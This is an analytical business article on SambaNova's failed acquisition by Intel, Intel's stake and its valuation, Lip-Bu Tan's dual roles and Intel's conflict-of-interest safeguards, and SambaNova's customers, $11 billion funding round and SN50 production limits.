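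The timing fits, since the Groq deal came between the report of a near-complete purchase and the report that talks had stalled. But the deal doesn't seem to have raised the price investors paid. One investor told The Information that the February round valued SambaNova at about $2 billion, according to 董's *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*. If that figure includes the $350 million of new money, as such figures usually do, the existing shares were worth about $1.65 billion, almost the same as Intel's reported price.

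For the shareholders, though, the two deals were quite different even at the same price. A cash sale to Intel would have meant giving up any later gains, while a funding round let them keep their shares. The Groq deal had just shown how much a large buyer might pay for an inference chip company, so it may have made them less willing to sell without raising the price new investors would pay.

SambaNova's chief executive, Rodrigo Liang, gave a simpler explanation, according to the financial research site Fintool. He said the company stayed independent because of its momentum, and that it was "very quickly obvious to all of us" that this was the best path. Chief executives usually describe failed sales this way, but SambaNova did have other investors to turn to. Bloomberg reported that it had signed term sheets with some of them before the Groq deal.

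Intel may also have had doubts. Reuters reported that supporters of the purchase argued SambaNova would bring technology and engineers for building AI chips, but that people inside Intel disagreed about this. None of these explanations has been proven, and Reuters said in April that it had been unable to determine why the purchase didn't happen.

### What the companies agreed in February

In its announcement of 24 February, SambaNova says that the companies "have entered into a planned multi-year strategic collaboration". The phrase is odd, because it leaves open whether they had agreed on the collaboration or only on planning one. The company then lists three areas that the work "is expected to" cover:

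| Area | What the companies planned |
|---|---|
| AI cloud | SambaNova expands its cloud service on Xeon servers, with standard designs, deployment guides and help from system integrators and software companies |
| Combined systems | SambaNova's racks work together with Intel's processors, accelerators and network products |
| Joint selling | Both companies market and sell the results through Intel's business, cloud and partner channels |

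All three were plans. The announcement contains no end date, minimum purchase or sales target, and it doesn't commit either company to work only with the other. The second area has since produced the joint systems the companies showed from June to November.

According to Intel's proxy statement, the company paid part of its investment in February and expected to pay the rest once regulators had approved it. This explains why SambaNova says that Intel "plans to make a strategic investment" but, a few paragraphs later, thanks Intel Capital for its "strong participation" in the round.

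A purchase would have given Intel control over SambaNova's engineers, its compiler and the design of its next chip. The collaboration gives Intel a customer for its Xeons and a product to sell alongside them, but leaves SambaNova free to pair its chips with Nvidia's GPUs, as it did in June and July. But Intel risked far less money and didn't have to choose between SambaNova's chips and its own. In a statement quoted by Fintool, Intel presented the combination as an option for suitable customers "as Intel's GPU-based solutions come online". The partnership therefore sounds partly like a stopgap until Intel has more AI chips to sell.

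### Intel's investment and what it implies

Intel invested less than people close to the round had expected. As of 6 February, it planned to invest about $100 million and possibly as much as $150 million, according to Reuters' *Vista Equity Partners and Intel to lead investment in AI chip startup* (2026). It paid $35 million that month and planned to add $15 million. With the $10 million from October, that would make $60 million. The reason isn't public. The round was oversubscribed, so SambaNova may not have needed more from Intel.

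The exact amounts come from Intel's March proxy statement to shareholders. Intel had to disclose deals in which its executives have a personal interest, and it listed the four companies involved without naming them. Dastin and Cherney compared the details with other public statements and identified "Company D" as SambaNova. The match is hard to doubt, because Company D closed a Series E round in February 2026 and Tan has chaired its board since November 2017.

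The proxy statement lists the stakes of Intel Capital and of the funds affiliated with Tan:

| Shareholder | Before the Series E round | After the February payments | After Intel's further $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Capital | 6.8% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Funds affiliated with Tan | 10.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The last column assumes that SambaNova also raises whatever remained of its planned financing.

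These percentages reveal roughly what SambaNova was worth in the round, which the company didn't announce. If $15 million buys 0.8 percent of the company, then the whole company is worth

$15 million ÷ 0.008 ≈ $1.9 billion

Intel rounds its percentages, so the true difference could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 points. That puts the value between about $1.7 billion and $2.1 billion.

This simple division gives a slightly high result. SambaNova creates new shares for the $15 million, which makes every existing share a slightly smaller part of the company, including those Intel already has. Its 8.2 percent shrinks by about 0.07 points, so the new money has to buy about 0.87 points to bring the total to 9.0. The value then comes out at about $1.7 billion, with a range of $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion. (This assumes that little other new money came in at the same time. That seems right, because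 otherwise the stake of the Tan funds would have fallen below 9.8 percent.)

The February changes offer a second way to calculate it. With its SAFE included, Intel Capital paid $45 million and its stake rose by 1.4 points. The Tan funds paid $15 million, also including their SAFE, and their stake fell by 1.1 points because others bought so much more. For each shareholder,

new stake = old stake × (1 − new money ÷ company value) + own payment ÷ company value

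Here "new money" is the total from all investors. Solving the two shareholders' equations for the two unknowns gives a company value of about $1.7 billion and about $310 million of new money. The calculation assumes that everyone paid the same price per share, although SAFE investors often get a discount. A 20 percent discount would raise the value by only about $50 million.

Both methods give about $1.7 billion, less than the $2 billion figure the investor gave The Information. If $310 million of that was new money, the existing shares were worth only about $1.4 billion. This is further evidence against the idea that SambaNova turned Intel down because new investors offered a higher price.

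### Did Intel pay the other $15 million?

Intel has probably paid for its investment in SambaNova, but no public document confirms it. Intel had made the payment conditional on "required regulatory approvals". US antitrust authorities completed their review of the investment on 1 May, according to a regulatory notice reported in *Intel's Sambanova deal gets U.S. antitrust clearance* (Godoy, 2026).

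Such a small payment needed a review because the US rules are based on the total value of the shares a buyer would hold afterwards, and 9.0 percent of SambaNova was worth about $155 million at the February price. This could also explain why Intel split its investment in two. The review ended early with no action against the deal, which doesn't mean that the authorities endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *US Antitrust Authorities Complete Review of Intel’s SambaNova Investment* (2026).

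After the antitrust review was complete, few obstacles to the payment remained. 董 reports that in June The Information put Intel's stake at about 9 percent. That figure is consistent with Intel having paid, but The Information may have used the planned figure that Reuters published in April.

### What the stake is worth

The next funding round greatly raised the value of the stake. On 8 July, SambaNova (2026) announced that it had raised $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $11 billion, which includes the new money. The shares that existed before the round were therefore worth $10 billion.

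It is tempting to multiply Intel's 9.0 percent by $11 billion, which gives $990 million. But the new investors received one-eleventh of the company, so all earlier stakes shrank by the same proportion. The table shows the effect with and without the $15 million payment, leaving out any shares Intel bought in July:

| Intel's stake before July | Value without dilution, at $11 billion | Stake after dilution | Value after dilution |
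|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | $902 million | 7.5% | $820 million |
| 9.0% | $990 million | 8.2% | $900 million |

Intel Capital also took part in the July round (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*), but the amount it invested isn't public. To keep Intel's stake at 9.0 percent, it would have had to buy 9 percent of the new shares, for $90 million. In July, SambaNova expected to take in more money within weeks (Quartz, 2026). Further share sales would lower Intel's percentage again unless it bought more, but they wouldn't lower the dollar value of its existing shares if the new investors paid the July price.

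Intel's current stake is therefore unknown. It was most likely at least 8.2 percent after the first part of the July round, or 7.5 percent in the less likely case that the $15 million never arrived.

The shares Intel bought for $60 million would have been worth $300 million to $350 million on paper by July. The price per share had risen nearly sixfold since February if SambaNova was worth $1.7 billion then, and fivefold if it was worth $2 billion. Intel can't easily sell the shares, because they don't trade on an exchange and the July price is only what a group of investors agreed to pay for newly issued shares.

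At the July price, SambaNova's existing shares were worth six times the $1.6 billion Intel would have paid, though that value includes the money investors put in in February. Outside investors set the price about six months after the earliest date expected for Intel's purchase. Intel could hardly have counted on the same gain, because those investors were buying into an independent company that could work with any GPU maker, and Intel's earlier purchases of Nervana and Habana had brought it little success in AI chips.

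## Lip-Bu Tan's roles at Intel and SambaNova

Lip-Bu Tan was on both sides of Intel's talks to buy SambaNova. He has run Intel since March 2025 and has chaired SambaNova's board since November 2017, and venture funds affiliated with him own about a tenth of SambaNova. He should have wanted a high price as SambaNova's chairman and a low one as Intel's chief executive. The purchase fell through, but he still holds both positions while the two companies develop and sell products together.

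### Tan's positions and interests

Tan founded the venture capital firm Walden International, which has invested in technology companies for more than three decades. He previously ran Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Five months after he became Intel's chief executive, he was still Walden's chairman and the founding managing partner of two other venture firms, Walden Catalyst and Celesta, according to Fortune (2025). In one of his first presentations in the job, he talked up his 251 chip-related investments.

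Walden co-led SambaNova's $56 million Series A round in 2018, and Tan has invested in every round since, according to 张, in *陈立武：英特尔最初是内存公司，正探索“下一代内存架构”，已挖来SK海力士的人才*. Tan was on SoftBank's board when it led the large 2021 round, and SoftBank declined to tell Reuters whether he had helped persuade it to invest. In 2024 Tan became SambaNova's executive chairman, hoping to speed up its growth. That August he left Intel's board, which he had joined in 2022, and seven months later he returned as Intel's chief executive.

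By a rough calculation, Tan's interests in the two sides of the purchase talks were unequal. The funds affiliated with him held 10.9 percent of SambaNova, so each extra $100 million on the price would have brought them about $11 million, if all shares counted equally. Tan also owns Intel shares, some of which he bought with his own money (Ehsan, 2026, *Lip-Bu Tan Put $20 Million Into Intel and Is Down $4.8 Million*). But Intel has about 5 billion shares, so the same $100 million would have cost its shareholders about 2 cents per share. The funds also manage money for other investors, and Tan's personal share of their gains isn't public.

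In hindsight, the purchase would have been a bad deal for the funds. At the reported $1.6 billion, their stake would have brought in about $174 million, or less after SambaNova's debts. At the price investors paid in July 2026, the 9.8 percent they held after the February round was worth about $980 million. Tan had little reason to expect this in the summer of 2025, when SambaNova was running out of cash and his funds risked losing much of their investment.

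Soon after joining Intel, Tan reversed a plan to spin off Intel Capital, the company's venture arm, and had the unit report directly to him. Three sources told Reuters that its investment committee would consist only of Tan and the finance chief, David Zinsner. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Qualcomm have venture arms too, but Reuters found that none of their chief executives both oversees the venture arm and leads unrelated investment firms.

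Intel Capital had already invested alongside Tan or his firms at least 12 times between 2019 and his appointment, but he now heads the company making the investments. Two of Reuters' sources said that some Intel employees felt obliged to explore deals with his companies to win his support.

### How Intel's safeguards work

Intel's rules combine a written policy on related-party transactions, which are deals in which an insider has a personal interest, with recusal rules that it introduced after Tan arrived. Intel describes the policy in its March 2026 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. The recusal rules are known only through Reuters' sources. For an investment in one of Tan's companies, the process is roughly this:

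1. Intel's legal and finance staff check whether the deal exceeds $120,000 and whether it belongs to a category that the policy exempts.
2. Tan stays out of the meetings at which Intel's board or Intel Capital's investment committee decides on the deal, and he doesn't vote.
3. If it is an Intel Capital investment, Zinsner makes the decision for the committee.
4. The board's Audit Committee determines whether Tan has a material interest. It can approve the deal, ratify it afterwards or rescind it.
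5. If Tan's interest is material, Intel discloses the deal in its next proxy statement.

Zinsner's role is the weakest part of the arrangement. When Tan recuses himself, Zinsner is the only member left on the two-person committee. Even if he judges every deal on its merits, he has to decide whether to invest Intel's money in companies partly owned by Tan, his boss.

The Audit Committee is a much stronger check. In January 2026 it had four members, all independent directors. Under the policy, they review the material facts and may consider the size of the insider's interest, how the terms compare with those available to an outsider, and whether Intel could get something similar elsewhere. But others have usually chosen and negotiated the deal before the committee sees it, so its members can more easily stop a bad investment than find out which better ones Intel passed over.

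As Reuters describes Intel's recusal rules, they keep Tan out of decision meetings but don't prevent him from proposing a deal. Three of Reuters' sources said Tan himself pitched Intel's board on buying SambaNova. According to CTech, the disagreement inside Intel was partly about how specialized SambaNova's chips are.

The main exemption covers small deals with companies in which the insider is only a director, an ordinary employee or an owner of less than 10 percent. Intel treats these as "pre-cleared" if they amount to no more than $1 million or 2 percent of the other company's annual revenue, whichever is greater. Other exemptions include certain charitable gifts, executive pay, routine banking services and transactions that benefit all shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

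Intel's investments in SambaNova were too large for this exemption. Even the smallest, $10 million in October 2025, would have qualified only if SambaNova's annual revenue were at least $500 million. The exemption could matter more for ordinary business between the companies, such as a $900,000 order, which is below the limit. However, Tan's job as executive chairman may rule out the exemption anyway.

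Under Intel's code of conduct, employees should watch for conflicts from owning part of "an Intel supplier, customer, or competitor". SambaNova is arguably all three. It buys Xeon processors, it sells AI chips in a market Intel wants to enter, and Intel is one of its customers, according to a report by The Information that 董 relays. This makes recusal difficult. Tan can recuse himself from a vote on an investment, but he can't stay out of Intel's whole AI strategy. The value of his funds' shares also depends on how much effort Intel puts into its own AI chips and which of SambaNova's rivals it works with.

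### The Rivos case

Tan had a similar conflict over Rivos, another AI chip startup. He was its chairman and a shareholder when he proposed in the summer of 2025 that Intel buy it. Intel's board turned him down because he had a conflict of interest in representing both companies and had no AI strategy that would justify the purchase, according to three people who spoke to Reuters.

Tan then asked a subordinate to present a new AI plan, which led to talks about a partnership with Rivos. Meanwhile Meta, which had been interested in Rivos for some time, made an offer for the company, prompting Intel to bid as well. Meta then raised its offer. Rivos had been seeking a $2 billion valuation from investors earlier that year, but some of the sources put Meta's final package at around $4 billion. Meta announced the purchase in September.

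The board's first response shows that it was willing to refuse Tan. One of his subordinates then proposed a new plan that addressed the board's objection about strategy, but Tan's conflict of interest was unchanged. Reuters doesn't report who approved Intel's bid or whether Tan took part in the decision.

Intel lost the bidding for Rivos, so its shareholders suffered no obvious harm, and Meta bore the extra cost. Tan stood to gain as a Rivos shareholder whichever company won, though the size of his profit isn't public. An Intel bid can therefore benefit Tan even when Intel buys nothing, and a rule about who votes on the final purchase does little to prevent that.

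SambaNova had no known rival bidder like Meta, and there is no sign that Intel's interest raised its price in the same way.

### What the proxy statement disclosed

US disclosure rules use the same $120,000 threshold as Intel's policy, but they let a company wait until its next annual proxy statement to disclose a transaction. Intel had published its previous proxy statement in the week after Tan started, so it did not give shareholders its account of its October 2025 investment in SambaNova until late March 2026, a month after the February round.

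The filing also covers investments in three other companies, which Dastin and Cherney identified as well. The amounts in the table cover April 2025 to March 2026 and leave out the further $15 million that Intel planned to invest in SambaNova:

| Company | Business | Invested by Intel Capital | Invested by funds affiliated with Tan | Those funds' stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Glass Solutions | Materials for chip packaging | $8 million | $11 million | 9.6% |
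| EPIC Microsystems | Power management chips | $3.4 million | $2.2 million | 11.8% |
| OPAQUE Systems | AI technology | $2.3 million | $2 million | 15.2% |
| SambaNova | AI chips and systems | $45 million | $15 million | 9.8% |

Intel says its Audit Committee reviewed and approved all of these deals. SambaNova received more than three quarters of the money from Intel Capital. Tan's son Andrew sits on EPIC's board.

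The funds' own investments count somewhat in Tan's favor. They put new money into all four companies around the same time as Intel, so he wasn't simply using Intel to pay for risks his funds no longer wanted to take. At 3D Glass Solutions, they invested more than Intel did. In SambaNova's February round, however, they added only $5 million, a seventh of what Intel invested. Intel's money helped protect the much larger investment the funds had made in earlier years.

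Intel told Dastin and Cherney that it owned shares in three of the four companies before Tan became chief executive. The exception seems to be EPIC, for which the filing mentions no earlier stake. Intel also said that long-time investors in a specialized industry can be expected to have overlapping investments. This is a fair point about how the investments began, but Intel still had to decide whether to put more money into each company after Tan took over.

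Intel didn't say whether the list was complete. It could have included proteanTecs, an Israeli chip technology company. Intel Capital increased its stake in proteanTecs in a funding round announced in September 2025, according to Reuters, and Tan had holdings in the company through two of his investment firms. None of the four descriptions in the filing fits proteanTecs. Intel's additional investment may have been small enough for the exemption, or Intel may have concluded that Tan's interest wasn't material.

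The entry for SambaNova covers only the funding rounds. It doesn't mention the failed purchase or any business under the new collaboration, which was a month old at the time.

### Critics and defenders

Two corporate governance experts told Reuters in December 2025 that deals between Intel and Tan's portfolio companies raised red flags. They said Tan should have sold his investments, put them in a blind trust or set up a special committee of the board. Intel declined to say whether he had done any of this.

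Selling his SambaNova shares would have removed Tan's financial interest, but shares in a private company that is short of cash are hard to sell at a good price. In a blind trust, a trustee would have managed the shares without telling Tan what happened to them, but he would still have known that the trust started with SambaNova shares, and he would still have chaired the company. A special committee of independent directors, with its own advisers, could have run the purchase talks from the start, so that nobody who reported to Tan had to negotiate with his company. That seems the most practical choice for a single large purchase, though some lawyers say such committees aren't always necessary.

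Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Intel's board whether Tan had sold his interests in Chinese companies with reported links to the military, and that President Trump called on Tan to resign. Tan promised in a letter shared with the board to give up his Chinese holdings and put any proceeds in a blind trust, according to China Money Network's *Intel’s China Ties Drew Trump’s Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026), but the promise didn't cover SambaNova.

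One of Reuters' sources said Intel's board knew about the possible conflicts when it hired Tan and accepted them in the hope that he could revive a company that had lost $19 billion the year before. His connections helped Intel raise $5 billion from Nvidia and $2 billion from SoftBank. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said Tan's wide view of the industry is "helpful for Intel". People familiar with Tan's thinking said he sees no conflict and believes his roles make him uniquely able to negotiate deals that benefit everyone involved.

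One of the two critics, Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, partly agrees, saying that Intel shouldn't rule out good investments just because its chief executive is well connected. But the critics object mainly to Tan's ownership, and most of the benefits his defenders describe come from his connections. He could introduce Intel to SambaNova, and explain its technology better than most people, even if his funds owned none of the company.

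The rise in SambaNova's value since February is evidence that Tan judged the company well, but it doesn't show that Intel's process would have stopped a bad deal.

Peddie reports in *OK, no wedding, but can we still date?* that Intel confirmed Tan had recused himself from its deliberations on the February partnership. Peddie argues that recusal doesn't fully resolve the conflict of interest, while a purchase would have. A purchase would have ended Tan's double role, but it would also have required Intel to agree on a price for all of SambaNova, the decision in which his interests conflicted most. The partnership involves less money at a time, but the conflict recurs with every new investment or joint product.

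### Developments since April 2026

After Intel published its proxy statement, Taylor told Dastin and Cherney that he didn't see anything inherently wrong with how Intel had disclosed the deals. He didn't withdraw his earlier concerns about the deals themselves.

Shareholders didn't seem troubled either. On 13 May they re-elected all 11 directors. The voting results published by Boardroom Alpha show about 3.2 billion votes for Tan, or 99 percent of the votes on his election, including abstentions. Shareholders were voting on his board seat, not his investments, but they had received the details of the SambaNova deal seven weeks earlier. The same day, as Intel had announced, Craig Barratt, who had joined the board in November 2025, succeeded Frank Yeary as independent chair.

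Tan has kept his position at SambaNova and speaks publicly for the company. In June, before the July funding round, he said SambaNova could raise $800 million to $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, according to *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026).

In July, another deal raised questions about Tan's business contacts. Cherney and Hals (2026) reported in *Intel providing chip technology to startup led by co-investor of Tan* that Intel had given a new startup, RosaicLabs, access to the technology behind its low-power Atom processors, which it has rarely licensed to others. Rosaic's chief executive, Amarjit Gill, has long invested alongside Tan and helped him build the founding team at Rivos. Intel declined to comment. Cherney and Hals don't report that Tan owns any of Rosaic. If he doesn't, Intel's related-party policy probably doesn't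 apply, because it covers insiders and their immediate families but not their business partners.

Intel's next proxy statement is due in spring 2027. If the Audit Committee considers Tan's interest in the July round material, the filing should show how much Intel invested in SambaNova and whether his funds invested again.

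## Customers, funding and production since the launch

SambaNova announced five large deals for its chips between February and November 2026. The partners include a bank that wants to test the hardware and a server maker that will resell it. The largest published commitment, $3.5 billion, comes from a cloud company that two of SambaNova's investors set up.

| Announced | Company | Form of the deal | Published size | Status when announced |
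|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | SoftBank Corp. | First customer for the SN50 | – | Planned |
| June | Vector Core Compute | "Compute commitment" | $3.5 billion | Running at one site, on SN40s |
| July | JPMorganChase | Choice of SN40 and SN50 for its own data centers | – | Testing still to come |
| October | Oracle | Plan to deploy SN50 racks in its cloud | – | Planned |
| November | Supermicro | Agreement to build and sell SN50 systems | 10,000 chips | Planned, in phases |

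### Customers who are also investors

SoftBank Corp., the telecom arm of the SoftBank group, plans to use the SN50 in new AI data centers in Japan. SambaNova's launch announcement gives no number of chips, price or date, but it quotes a SoftBank vice president on "standardizing on SN50", which sounds like more than a trial. Bloomberg's *Intel-Backed SambaNova Raises Cash, Touts SoftBank Chip Contract* (2026) reported more cautiously that SoftBank was "preparing to use" the technology. SoftBank Corp. already hosts SambaNova's cloud service for developers in the region, and the wider group led SambaNova's 2021 funding round.

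Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital founded Vector Core Compute, the cloud company that hosted the June demonstration. They also led SambaNova's February funding round and invested again in July.

In its own announcement, Vista Equity Partners (2026) says a "$3.5 billion compute commitment to SambaNova" backs the new company. Vista doesn't specify how many years the commitment covers, which chips it includes or what happens if the cloud company can't find enough users. The first site, in Los Angeles, opened on 3 June with SN40 chips for decode. Sites in Chicago, Seattle and Phoenix were in development, and the company plans to expand to more than 50 US metropolitan areas. Rodrigo Liang, SambaNova's chief executive, called the deployment the largest commercial one in SambaNova's history.

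The price of an SN50 rack isn't public, but at an illustrative $1 million each, the whole commitment would buy 3,500 racks, or 56,000 chips. Split evenly among 50 cities, each city would get 70 racks, which would draw 1.4 MW on average without the GPUs for prefill. Existing data centers could supply that much power, so the plan is at least consistent with SambaNova's pitch for air-cooled sites. But Los Angeles is the only site described as running in the announcement.

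Vista owns part of SambaNova, co-owns the cloud company that buys from SambaNova, and controls more than 90 software companies that could use the cloud service. Together AI, the cloud's first commercial customer, is giving those software companies early access to its inference platform. These ties make the machines more likely to be used, but they also make the commitment weaker evidence of outside demand. A large order raises the value of Vista's SambaNova shares whether or not the cloud company later makes money.

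A third investor may also become a customer. First Data, a Saudi company that joined the February round, wants to use SambaNova's technology for AI services in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East. In the launch announcement, its chairman talked about investing in SambaNova's "platforms" but didn't mention an order.

### JPMorganChase, Oracle and smaller customers

JPMorganChase is a more independent endorsement. According to SambaNova, the bank chose the company in July as "an inference infrastructure partner" and is deploying SN40 and SN50 systems on its own premises. The bank's infrastructure chief, Darrin Alves, said it was "looking forward to testing" their speed and security on its workloads. That sounds like an early stage, in which a bank of this size might install a few racks or a few hundred. (Deutscher lists JPMorgan among the investors in SambaNova's July round, but SambaNova's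 announcement names it only as a customer.)

SambaNova and Oracle announced a collaboration on 27 October. *SambaNova and Oracle Collaborate to Bring High-Performance Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) says that Oracle "plans to deploy" SN50 racks for AI labs. Blake (2026), in *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI*, describes the chips as hosted in Oracle's data centers. Hosting could mean that Oracle buys the racks and rents them out, in which case SambaNova would be paid up front. It could also mean that Oracle provides space and power for racks owned by SambaNova or someone else, in which case SambaNova might have to finance the hardware.

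The same day it picked SambaNova, Oracle also agreed to run Cerebras machines in its data centers from 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027*) and announced that it would offer Google's TPUs (Oracle, 2026). An AI lab that wants fast tokens from Oracle will therefore be able to compare the SN50 directly with Cerebras, its strongest competitor on speed. The comparison could help SambaNova if the SN50 is as economical as the company says, but Oracle can also order more of whichever machine its customers prefer.

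Two smaller customers are easier to assess. SambaNova (2026) announced in November that the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) is tripling the SambaNova system it runs for researchers across the country. A $5 million award from the National Science Foundation supports the expansion. The award is tiny next to $3.5 billion, but it enlarges a system TACC already uses, and the money comes from a public agency with no shares in SambaNova. It isn't clear whether the new machines use SN50s.

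The other is General Compute, the inference cloud that published the rebuttal to TileRT. It runs on the older SN40L and planned to start using SN50s for decode in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *SambaNova as Supplier and Competitor*. Sacra points out a conflict in this relationship, because SambaNova competes for some of the same customers as the clouds that buy its chips and depend on its software. SambaNova sells access to models through its own cloud, dedicated systems to businesses, and a package for operators that want to start an inference cloud.

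Blake also reports SambaNova's October partnership with Emergys, which provides professional and managed services to businesses that use AI agents. Emergys can help SambaNova's customers get their systems running, but the partnership isn't an order for chips.

### Supermicro and the 10,000 chips

Supermicro, a large American server maker, agreed in November to build, test, sell and support systems that combine SN50s with Nvidia GPUs. *SambaNova SN50 Chips to Power Supermicro's New Inference Racks* (2026) places these systems in Supermicro's range of standard data center components, so a customer could order them with the rest of a data center's equipment. The first buyers are supposed to be smaller cloud companies and national AI clouds, followed by businesses with their own data centers.

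The companies are "initially planning for 10,000 SN50 chips", according to The CODEW's *Hardware Watch* (2026), which fairly describes this as an announcement about a sales channel rather than demand. Nexithon Technologies found no purchase commitment, price or shipping date, and the companies hadn't specified the GPU model or the ratio of GPUs to SN50s. No public commitment requires Supermicro to take the chips if its customers don't order the systems.

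The agreement could still matter a great deal because SambaNova is small, and a cloud operator that buys hundreds of racks wants a supplier that will install them, replace broken parts and still be in business in five years. Supermicro can offer this in many countries. But it also sells Nvidia's systems, so it has little reason to push the SN50 on customers who would be happy with GPUs alone.

In physical terms, the plan is moderate. At 16 chips per rack, 10,000 chips make 625 racks. At an average of 20 kW each, they would draw

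625 × 20 kW = 12.5 MW

and almost 19 MW if every rack reached its 30 kW maximum at once. With the July demonstration's ratio of four H200s to 16 SN50s, the racks would also need 2,500 GPUs for prefill. At 10.2 kW for a server with eight GPUs, these would add about 3.2 MW.

The 10,000 chips would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 18,400 TB/s, equal to only 32 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The plan would still be a big step for SambaNova, because at the hypothetical price of $1 million per rack it would bring in $625 million, about a quarter of what the company has raised from investors.

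### The $11 billion valuation

On 8 July, SambaNova completed what it called the first close of its $1 billion Series F round, meaning that the first investors had put in their money and others could still join. The investment firm General Atlantic led the round, and Seligman Ventures, T. Rowe Price and Capital Group also made significant investments. Other investors included Intel Capital and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. SambaNova said it would use the money to expand capacity, develop products and install more systems for customers.

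The July round valued SambaNova at $11 billion, up from a reported $2 billion or so in February. Sacra's *SambaNova Systems* instead compares it with the previous disclosed valuation, $5.1 billion in 2021, which makes the rise look much less abrupt. It puts the total raised since 2017 at about $2.49 billion, so the July round supplied 40 percent of the total.

SambaNova doesn't publish its revenue, so outsiders can't compare this valuation with its sales. The only large figure available is the $3.5 billion commitment. If Vector Core Compute spends the money evenly over five years, SambaNova will receive $700 million a year, and the valuation is about 16 times that. Over three years, it would receive $1.17 billion a year, and the valuation would be about nine times that. Investors often pay such multiples for fast-growing companies, but here one customer, backed by two of SambaNova's investors,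 would account for most of the known business.

The timing also suggests that the commitment mattered, since Vista and Cambium announced it five weeks before the funding round. SambaNova had other good news between February and July, including its design with Intel, its selection by JPMorganChase and outside tests of a working SN50. In February, investors had to rely mainly on SambaNova's own performance figures. Nvidia's deal with Groq probably made them more optimistic about inference chips in general, but it can't explain the jump by itself because it came before the February round.

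The price is somewhat less likely to be inflated because General Atlantic and Capital Group weren't among the investors that SambaNova named in February, so they had no earlier stake from that round to defend. Investors who put in this much money normally see a company's accounts and main contracts first, so they may know that the commitment is firm or that SambaNova has other large orders. But they are also betting on growth. To reach annual sales of $1.1 billion, a tenth of its valuation, from hardware alone, SambaNova would have to sell 1,100 racks every year at $1 million each, almost twice the number in the entire Supermicro plan.

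### Has the SN50 shipped?

In February, SambaNova promised to ship the SN50 to customers later that year. The July and November demonstrations prove that the hardware works, but not that SambaNova can deliver it in quantity.

Most of the customer announcements describe future plans. Oracle was still planning its deployment at the end of October, and the Supermicro agreement in November had no shipping date. General Compute is a likely early recipient because of its fourth-quarter plan, as is SoftBank. Some of these companies may well have had SN50s by early December, but the deals don't establish that. SambaNova had until the end of December to keep its promise.

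It is also unclear whether the SN50 had become available on SambaCloud, the company's own cloud service, by then, and if so, when. SambaNova announced several new models for the service in the second half of the year, including MiniMax M3 in August and GLM-5.3 in November. These additions aren't evidence that the service used the SN50, because an SN40 has as much HBM and can hold the same models. The headlines of these posts don't mention a chip, while those about the tests and demonstrations prominently mention the SN50. This suggests that the cloud still ran mainly on older chips, though headlines are weak evidence.

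While SN50s are scarce, SambaNova has a reason to delay adding them to its own cloud, SambaCloud, because every rack it installs there is one it can't deliver to a paying customer. But a public service would let anyone measure the chip's speed under ordinary load, and might win over buyers who don't trust demonstrations.

### What could limit production

With two logic dies per SN50, 10,000 chips need 20,000 good dies from TSMC. A standard silicon wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of this size, so if half of them worked, SambaNova would need about 670 wafers. This is a small order for TSMC, which produces millions of wafers a year. A small customer is more likely to have trouble getting capacity when a process is in demand, since TSMC has every reason to serve its largest customers first. SambaNova also has to order months ahead, before it knows how many racks it will sell. The money from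 the July round should help with that.

After that, the dies have to go into a package with the HBM. This takes specialized production lines, because the connections between memory and logic are much finer than those on an ordinary circuit board. Liang's argument that HBM2E avoids the crowded market for newer memory doesn't apply to this step, because SambaNova needs packaging capacity just as the makers of HBM3E-based chips do.

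Memory may be the tightest limit on production. With 64 GB per chip, 10,000 SN50s need 640 TB of HBM2E, or 40,000 stacks if each holds 16 GB, a common size for this type. The 56,000 chips that $3.5 billion might buy would need 224,000 stacks. Memory makers are moving to newer types, and they usually let customers place a final order before ending a product. If HBM2E is discontinued, SambaNova would have to guess how many SN50s it will sell over the chip's remaining life. Ordering too little would end production early, while ordering too much would tie up cash in memory that newer chips may not use.

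DDR5 is easier to find but could become expensive. With 512 GB per chip, 10,000 chips need 80,000 modules of 64 GB, or 320,000 at the 2 TB maximum. The jump in memory prices in 2026 therefore affects the SN50 more than a chip without its own DDR. Customers can order less DDR5, but that leaves less room for stored prompts and idle models.

Assembling the racks should be the smallest of these problems. Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, and Intel joined the work on complete racks in June, according to Nexithon Technologies, and Supermicro is contributing its own factories. But these companies can build racks only as fast as SambaNova can supply finished chips.
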